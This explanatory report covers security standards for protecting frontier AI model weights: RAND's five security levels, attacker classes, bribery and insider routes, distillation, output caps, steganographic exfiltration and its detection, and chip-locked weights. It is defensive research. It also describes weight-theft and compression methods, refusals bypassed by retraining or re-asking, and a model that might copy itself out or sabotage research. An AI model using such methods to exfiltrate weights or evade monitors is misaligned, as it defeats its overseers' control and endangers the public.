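# Security standards for frontier AI developers and the duty to prevent misuse by others

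## Model weights, the ways they can be misused, and who holds them

Security standards for frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers specify how these companies should protect their models from theft and limit the harm that other people can do with them. A frontier developer is a company that trains models among the most capable of their time. Only a few companies qualify, most of them in the United States and China. Their models write software, find weaknesses in computer systems and advise on laboratory work, all of which is useful to people with bad intentions.

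The first question is what a leading developer must do, on its networks and with its customers, to keep a dangerous ability away from people who would use it. The second is who owes that prevention to whom when a model trained in one country helps someone in a second country hurt people in a third. Much depends on the developer's home state, meaning the state where the company is based and whose law chiefly governs it. International lawyers ask whether such a state owes other states due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to them from its territory.

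### A costly file that is cheap to copy

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. They start out more or less random. During training, software runs huge amounts of text and images through the network, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to bring the next attempt slightly closer. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand, and everything it can do after training depends on its weights.

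Producing a model's weights is expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The research behind a model costs even more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Anyone who copies the finished weights benefits from both the research and the final run without paying for either. Spending has since risen steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances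 of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A trained model's weights are stored as a file that can be copied. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. A copy would fit on a portable drive or take about three and a half hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection, and the original would remain in place. The file's size can help defenders notice a theft, since few other transfers out of a company's network reach a terabyte.

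Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) named two further requirements: enough computing power, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated that running a leading model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a rack of specialised chips with enough memory to hold it. A hobbyist with only a laptop could not run it, but a company, a state, or anyone able to rent the machines could.

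The copy also lacks most of the model's safeguards. Many of these, such as filters on requests and answers, identity checks, monitoring and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's servers and were never part of the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does change the weights, but anyone who holds the file can change them again by training the model on examples in which it complies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, considers refusal training often easy to reverse in this way. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

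A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never properly learns the dangerous ability. This safeguard holds up better than others once the weights leave the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

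### Four routes from a developer to somebody else's harm

To compare the routes to misuse, suppose an American company finishes training a model called Alder. Before release, its testers find that Alder can coach a person with ordinary biology training through making a dangerous virus, including when an experiment fails and the person does not know why. This puts Alder over a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy, or a rule, calls for stronger safeguards. In another country, a small group with a rented laboratory wants to start an epidemic.

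Alder claims somewhat more than the published evidence had established by the end of 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of the experts in a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. Fewer trials have tested whether this ability helps real people, and their results are less consistent. Early trials found little or no advantage over an internet connection, while a later one found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill remain obstacles, though nobody knows quite how large they are.

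A hacker, a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service could steal a copy of Alder's weights. Retraining would remove the model's refusals, and Alder could not see what the copy was doing or correct it. The defence is security around the weights, which RAND grades on a five-level scale by the kind of attacker it can withstand. A group with a rented laboratory would probably not get through a serious company's defences by itself. The thief is more likely to be a state or a criminal syndicate, so the danger from the group depends on whether that thief sells the copy or fails to guard it.

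It is hard to say how often model weights are stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier pointed to leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and judged that at least one of the two, perhaps both, was among the strongest in existence when its developer permanently lost control of it. The two statements are compatible because people with access to legitimate copies leaked those models. The absence of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it looks, because an intelligence service that had stolen weights would have every reason to keep quiet.

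**Misuse through the ordinary service.** In this case, the group opens accounts, poses as a vaccine team, and spreads innocent-looking questions over several weeks. It never takes the weights, so securing them doesn't prevent this misuse. The company must rely on deployment safeguards, which limit what users can do with a running model, such as filters and account bans. The company can see when these safeguards fail and repair them, which it can't do with safeguards built into a copied file. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes extract harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that researchers have got past biological filters by claiming a legitimate purpose.

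Hackers' use of AI is better documented than any attempt to build a biological weapon with it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage from scouting a target to stealing its data, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling AI-written ransomware. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have a stake in how Congress sees the problem, though this testimony does not reflect well on them.

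**Distillation.** A rival company asks Alder a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies part of Alder's ability without access to the weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese company MiniMax did this to its Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges. Meserole stresses that the new model gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. It is less clear how much of Alder's virology ability would transfer. If the filters held, the rival would collect few answers about dangerous viruses, but it might well collect the general scientific reasoning behind them. The group then takes its questions to the rival's model. To prevent this, the developer has to detect and block mass collection, which is different from spotting a would-be poisoner because each question may be harmless on its own.

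**Open release.** The developer publishes Alder's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download without breaking in or lying about who they are. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* offers that model's full weights for research, deployment and further innovation. By Willison's count, seven firms were renting out access on the day the weights appeared, so users did not need their own rack of chips. The licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, but this would not deter people planning an epidemic.

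RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The developer's chance to prevent harm comes before release, when it can filter the training data, test what the model can do with its refusals removed, and decide whether to publish at all. Developers differ even in surface safeguards such as refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison.

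Refusing to publish weights, however, also means giving up the benefits of openness. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights allow research by people who could never afford to train such a model, versions for neglected languages, and use on private machines, where sensitive data need not go to an outside firm. Those benefits may well justify publishing a model with no dangerous abilities, but for Alder they would have to outweigh a risk that nobody could later undo.

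One route can also lead to another. A thief can post a stolen model online, and a company that has distilled a model can release the result. Once either happens, the original developer's filters and security can no longer prevent misuse of the released model. The remaining safeguards are outside AI. A firm that makes DNA to order can screen the group's order and refuse it, however the group got its advice, and public health agencies can watch for an outbreak.

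### Who holds the strongest models

In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are American, though Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. They keep the weights of their best models private. The strongest Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. The pressing worries about the American leaders' models are therefore theft and distillation, while the pressing worry about the Chinese models is open release, although American companies also release open-weight models.

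The companies behind the leaders trail by months. How many months depends on what the tester measures:

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, general ability | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
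| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

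A single ranking can be very misleading, as Kimi K3's results show. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages. A week later, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published the results of a simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

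The lag gives defenders time to prepare. AISI makes this point about hacking, where defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards. AISI also warns against applying its figures to other fields, so they don't show when an open-weight equivalent of Alder would appear. Still, if biology followed a roughly similar course, perfect security at Alder's developer would delay the group by months, and any further delay would depend on what other companies, under other governments, chose to train and publish.

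### Standards, commitments and laws

Three kinds of rule affect these companies, and people often confuse them in public debate. The first, a standard, describes good practice, such as a requirement that no employee can copy the weights alone. A research institute, an industry group or an official body can write one. It binds nobody until somebody adopts it, but people can use it to compare companies.

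A company can make a voluntary commitment to a government or in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards the company will apply. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company can generally rewrite its own policy, and the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment, unless a contract or a law against misleading the public applies.

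A law binds the company whether it agrees or not, and a public authority or a court can enforce it. Bengio and colleagues found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it legally required. Voluntary commitments and law can overlap. For example, a statute may require a company to publish a framework and then impose fines if the company doesn't follow it. Alder's developer might promise to meet a given security standard before it offers the model to customers, and its home state might hold it to that promise. The same statute would not usually apply to a foreign company that had distilled Alder and published the result.

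## The five-level scale for protecting model weights

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out RAND's five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways of stealing a model's weights, estimated how well each class could use each method, and worked out what defences a company would need against each class. They drew on published cases and interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers and six information security specialists in government.

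The scale covers only the risk that someone else obtains the weights or a close imitation of them, not misuse of the model through an ordinary account.

### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues call the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
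| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | SL4 |
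| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states on their highest priorities | SL5 |

The budgets cover only the operation itself. An OC4 attacker has $10 million to spend in addition to the tools, agents and legal cover that a state already has. RAND warns against judging a company's safety by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch, because a state may have developed it years ago for another target.

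The classes describe operations, and one government can run operations of several classes. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether the developer of Alder, the imaginary model that can coach someone through making a virus, needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants Alder.

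OC3 combines two very different kinds of attacker, criminal syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled researcher, for example, may have no money and little hacking skill, but can already log in. Nevo and colleagues group the two because they cost about the same to defend against. The defences only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

An attack vector is a distinct way for a thief to get closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues found 38 and grouped them into nine categories. They included a vector if they found a real-world case of it working, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said secret cases existed.

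Many of the real cases are mundane. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop, which a thief stole. Hackers got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system and took the financial details of 110 million customers. A frontier developer could make either mistake, by forgetting about a copy of the weights that a researcher made for an experiment or by trusting the firm that services its cooling system.

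The experts then scored each vector for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means an attempt has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacking software that staff have not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
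| Using other people's credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access system (4) | Exploiting a coding flaw in it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going round the security system (3) | Finding a less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reaching guarded data or networks (3) | Picking up signals that hardware leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
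| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These percentages assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score of 4 for bribery at OC3 therefore means that a capable criminal group would probably get useful help from an employee of such a company, not that it would probably steal the weights.

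Each defence against a vector is assigned to the lowest security level whose attacker scores more than 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Placing a trained agent in the company as a job applicant scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so those defences start at SL4. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for everyone below OC4, so protection against states needs measures that many companies have never considered. Nevo and colleagues then adjusted the results over several rounds of discussion with the experts, mainly to add backup defences in case others failed.

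The rule treats an attack with a score of 1 as too unlikely to defend against, but that score covers chances of success up to 20%. If five groups each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67%. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. A company with many enemies may therefore need some defences from the level above the one it is aiming for.

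### What each level adds

SL1 covers the precautions a sensible small company already takes, such as requiring two-step login, running antivirus software and installing updates within a couple of weeks.

**SL2** applies ordinary good practice everywhere. The company encrypts the weights and keeps them only on servers, never on laptops. Staff need a physical security key to use the weights, and the system records every use in a log that nobody can edit. The security team either blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them, and an outside firm tries to break in. But the whole development team may still have access to the weights, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

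**SL3** assumes that the attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or as someone using an employee's computer. Its main change is that even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working:

- They can use a few approved functions, for example one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run their own code beside the weights, in a closed environment that releases its output very slowly.
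- They can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

The slow environment limits how fast data can leave, which protects the weights because the file is so large. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a file as big as Kimi K3's would take about 445 years to transfer out, compared with three and a half hours over an ordinary office connection.

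SL3 also limits how many people have each type of access. RAND suggests at most 100 people with access to the slow environment, 50 with access to the closed room and 20 who can make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights. Staff with access are screened extensively every six months. The company also needs two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely.

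These rules would change how researchers work. RAND notes that many popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying its internals break the SL3 rules because they need full access to the weights. The experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could never be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

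At **SL4**, the most important defences no longer rely on software. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, which can be one machine or a whole data centre. Purpose-built hardware handles everything that goes in or out and accepts only simple requests. Even two people acting together can't reach the machines without further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights are delayed by at least 24 hours to give several people time to notice a malicious one. The number of independent layers rises to four, and the company checks the background of its investors as well as its staff.

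SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would help, but in mid-2024 the version for AI chips was not ready for everyday use.

SL4 also includes a hardware limit on the total data leaving the setup. RAND's example is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a model as big as Kimi K3, that is about 2.5 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 words of English. This might be enough for a single machine but would be far too little for a data centre serving millions of people. A company could divide its machines into many setups, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled 20 of them could then take, in a year, as much data as the whole file contains. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and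 cheap, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

### One bribe at four levels

Someone who wants Alder's weights might approach one of its engineers without admitting who they are or what they want. RAND points out that the recruiter can offer to pay the engineer for trying out a new product, or claim to be working for openness if the engineer finds the company too secretive.

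SL2 includes few measures against bribery because the experts thought OC1 and OC2 attackers were unlikely to succeed at it. If a lone hacker did bribe an engineer with access to the weights, the developer might well identify the engineer from the log, but perhaps only after the weights had been stolen.

A criminal syndicate has a much better chance, but SL3's defences are meant to stop it. The engineer it has paid can't read the weights and could get them out only very slowly. A colleague would have to approve any code change that removed this limit. Bribing one of the 20 people who can make copies would not be enough either, because others must approve each copy. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. This is only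 modestly encouraging, since it leaves out thieves who were never caught.

An intelligence service running an OC4 operation scores no higher than the syndicate on bribery alone, but it is more dangerous because it can combine bribery with other methods. It might recruit two engineers who approve each other's changes, use an undiscovered software flaw to switch off the output limit, or get its own agent hired. At SL4, the two engineers' change waits a day, during which people the service has not recruited can see it. The output limit is in the hardware, so nobody can remove it by editing code. Staff with direct access to the weights face vetting like that of the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons.

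SL4 makes this theft harder but not impossible. Nevo and colleagues define it as likely to stop "most" OC4 operations, and an OC5 operation would have more people to recruit and more time to do it. They would add constant supervision and complete isolation from outside networks to defend against OC5 operations.

### How far to trust the levels

Nevo and colleagues based the feasibility scores on expert opinion, combining numbers, ranges and remarks into a rough average. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They mostly agreed about attackers up to OC3 but disagreed about state attackers, where defence costs the most. Their views on the feasibility of model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

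Better evidence would be hard to get. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that an estimate based only on publicly known attacks would be too low, and that its own scores may be too low too.

The scores are also based on a victim at SL1, so they show where a company needs a defence but not how often the defence would work. The claim that SL3 would "likely" stop a criminal syndicate therefore rests on the experts' judgement of the whole package. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

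Some of the example figures are also inconsistent. RAND suggests that the slow environment at SL3 might release less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, but it also suggests giving each researcher a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 were fully used, the output would total 600 gigabytes a year, more than half the size of a one-terabyte model. To stay under 1%, a company would have to cut the allowances drastically.

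The scores are also from 2024, and Nevo and colleagues expected some to change quickly. They defined attackers partly by how many people they have and how many weeks they can spend, but AI can now do some of that work. For example, the freely downloadable Kimi K3 has completed one simulated attack. Attackers with an OC2 budget may therefore have some abilities that the table gives only to OC3. The SL3 defences would still be valid, but a company might need them against many more people.

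Critics object more broadly that security levels of any kind tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its policy. Alder's developer could follow every SL3 rule and still lose the weights through a route that no rule covers. Intelligence services also have techniques that are missing from the list. And when a necessary measure is too expensive, companies often adopt a weaker one and call it equivalent.

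Nevo and colleagues concede much of this. They call the benchmarks preliminary, say they are not meant to be used as a standard, and assume that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company Lahav runs, likewise says only that the benchmarks "roughly achieve" each level. Strictly, a company is at SL3 if it can stop an OC3 attacker by any means, and the list of measures is an informed guess at the minimum this takes.

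The list is fairly specific because general security frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, and companies can then reach wildly different ideas of good security. That may be acceptable when a company is risking only its own money, but it is harder to accept when the people at risk from a stolen model had no say in how its developer protected it.

The criticism is strongest when a company says it has reached a level because it has completed the list. The list is more reliable for showing that a company falls short. If a whole development team can copy the weights, the company is not at SL3, whatever else it has done. Testing can narrow the gap between completing the list and reaching the level, because testers attack the system itself, although no hired team has the resources of an OC5 operation. At SL3, RAND would give a skilled outside team employee credentials and a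 large budget, and would count the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole.

RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign. It warns that protecting model weights will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services carry out cyber or physical operations at home, since the government that ought to help prevent theft may be one of the likelier thieves.

### Why know-how is harder to protect

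A thief who can't get Alder's weights might try to learn how its developer produced them. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) extended RAND's scale to cover this kind of theft. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method or a way of choosing data. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

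The later study identifies 44 attack vectors, drawing on help from 20 specialists. It lists 38 as carried over from the earlier study and six as new, including former employees, drawing people out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are also in code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and many engineers need to know a technique to use it. Limiting how much data can leave the servers protects a terabyte of weights but not an idea that fits in a few sentences. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The specialists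 thought that even OC1 attackers could use several of the vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them at once, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model. The method would not help the group with the rented laboratory, but it could help a rival company or state train every later model.

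The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments, with labelled documents, access lists and monitoring for suspicious behaviour by staff. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy hired by the company would see only one area of its research. ISL4 also adds strict rules on foreign travel, remote work and what staff may publish.

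All this gets in the way of research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about whether strong protection was worth its drawbacks, though neither side denied those drawbacks or the danger. Specialists with an intelligence background mostly thought soundproof rooms and shielding against leaked signals were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

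Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide which insights to protect. Some insights are better published, since other researchers can build on them. A company might also reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods, accepting that a capable state could learn how to build a model like Alder even if it never stole Alder itself.

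## What it would take to keep out the best-resourced states

RAND designed SL5 to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, but in 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible" because several of the measures had yet to be developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out what a company would have to start building now to reach that level. It is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, so a company could meet every requirement in it and still fall short of SL5.

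The six authors run the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to make it possible for American companies to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. The draft, which no company has to follow, sets a target of 2028 or 2029. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

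### The company the draft has in mind

Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They also expect rival states to try to steal the model or, failing that, to sabotage it.

A company can cut its best model off from the internet if only its own researchers use it. Alder's developer wants customers, so it has to keep Alder connected, and much of the draft follows from that constraint.

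The draft also treats the model as a possible insider, because a badly trained AI might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues think that defences against spies would mostly work against such a model too, and they leave specific measures for a later version.

The draft's requirements are additions to Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the US government already uses. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which actions. The draft suggests operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two approvers of any operation on the weights to come from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

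Later versions of the SL5 standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, Impact Level 6 combines four sets of government requirements based on the NIST catalogue, and SL5 changes some of its choices and adds new controls. A company that already does classified work can therefore quickly see what else it would need.

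### From the building to the chip

The buildings follow the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive material. Every machine connected to a protected model sits in a Red Zone, a sealed, soundproofed enclosure that normally has no windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals from computers that a spy could otherwise read from outside. Nobody may use a wireless device. Interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that hold the weights have a second shield, which must reduce the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

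The network in these zones has no connection to the internet. It contains Weight Enclaves, smaller networks that hold the protected models and the chips that run them. Only code that the company has tested and signed may run in an enclave, so researchers can't try out new code there. They can do so in the wider network, where AI models may also run experiments in confined environments. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers use encrypted drives. These limits might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. One speculative workaround is to carry drives between the sites every day.

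Chips and other parts can arrive already compromised, so the company must inspect them, screen the people who develop them, and use more than one supplier where it can. It must also hold all incoming data on separate machines until automatic screening has cleared it, and people must review anything that looks suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening is good enough against a skilled attacker.

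The company assigns staff to five sensitivity levels according to what they can access. All staff complete a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months. People at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and those at the top accept limits on what they do after leaving.

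A private employer can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether any private vetting would be enough. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. The company's own security chief would certify the buildings, so it is unclear how much an outsider could rely on that certification.

### What a cap on outgoing data buys

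The limit on outgoing data is a last defence against theft, since it works even if the company never notices the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose Alder's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder with full use of a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need about 44 hours to copy them out. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, which would give the company far longer to notice, and a newer model might have overtaken Alder by then.

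A thief can steal a model's weights faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, pointed out that a thief can compress a model more than usual because the copy doesn't have to work until it has been repaired. They shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much data as its developer had used. It lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. They think 100-fold compression may be possible, mainly because the compressed weights of a much larger model stayed very close to the originals.

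The table shows how long it would take to send out each version of Alder's file. The last column shows how many customers the same connection could serve if demand never varied and each customer received 5,000 words of plain text a day, the usage that Brown and colleagues assume for a text-only service.

| Illustrative cap | Whole file | Shrunk 16 times | Shrunk 100 times | Text customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
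| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 3 hours | 27 minutes | 36 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 44 hours | 360,000 |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 40 months | 2.5 months | 12 days | 56,000 |

With 100-fold compression, the tighter of the first two caps gives no more time than the looser one does without compression. But a model that its developer already stores compactly would shrink less. Kimi K3's file uses about 4.5 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, so compressing it to the size that Brown and colleagues tested would make it about four times smaller. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, partly because a thief might need only some of the weights.

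The 50 gigabytes a month in the last row is RAND's limit for an isolated SL5 network. It is looser than RAND's example for SL4, which would let only 100 gigabytes of a file this size out in a year, but the two limits count different things. The SL5 limit includes drives and documents that several people have approved for removal, while the SL4 one covers only continuous connections.

A tight cap severely limits how many customers a company can serve. If each customer also wanted a one-megabyte picture every day, the 1-megabit connection could serve only about 10,000 people. Adding more capped machines would let the company serve more people but would weaken the cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

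One proposal is to check outgoing data instead of drastically reducing it. An intruder could hide the weights in ordinary answers, because a model often has several reasonable choices for the next word and the choice can carry a coded message. The model normally uses computer-generated random numbers to choose each word. A separate, trusted server with the same model and the same numbers can work out what the model should have written and flag any differences. Rounding errors in the chips cause a few innocent differences, so an intruder could still hide some data among them.

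In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the amount of information an intruder could send more than 200-fold. For Alder, the same cut would lengthen a theft at 100 megabits per second from 44 hours to about a year, without reducing the service. If the thief first compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft would take about 23 days.

Checking works much less well for small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a method that a company can apply after every answer without accumulating false alarms. But some attackers who knew the random numbers and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per word fragment escaped detection for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per fragment, leaking Alder's weights would take more than 500 trillion fragments. But a thief who already had an encrypted copy of Alder might need only the encryption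 key, and leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 fragments.

Nor does a network cap stop an employee from walking out with a drive.

### Weights that open only on approved chips

Another defence is a form of confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4. Only approved chips can decrypt the weights, so a stolen file is useless elsewhere. This depends on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove that it is genuine and show what software it is running.

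*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for developers who send their weights to customers' own data centres. The customer's machine first requests a one-time challenge from a key server. Its processors then sign a reply that links the challenge to a fingerprint of the running software and a temporary encryption key. The server checks that the signatures are valid, that the reply is fresh, and that nobody has revoked the chip's certificates. If the machine meets the developer's conditions, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine can use. The developer can withdraw access later, but this would not recover weights already copied in readable form.

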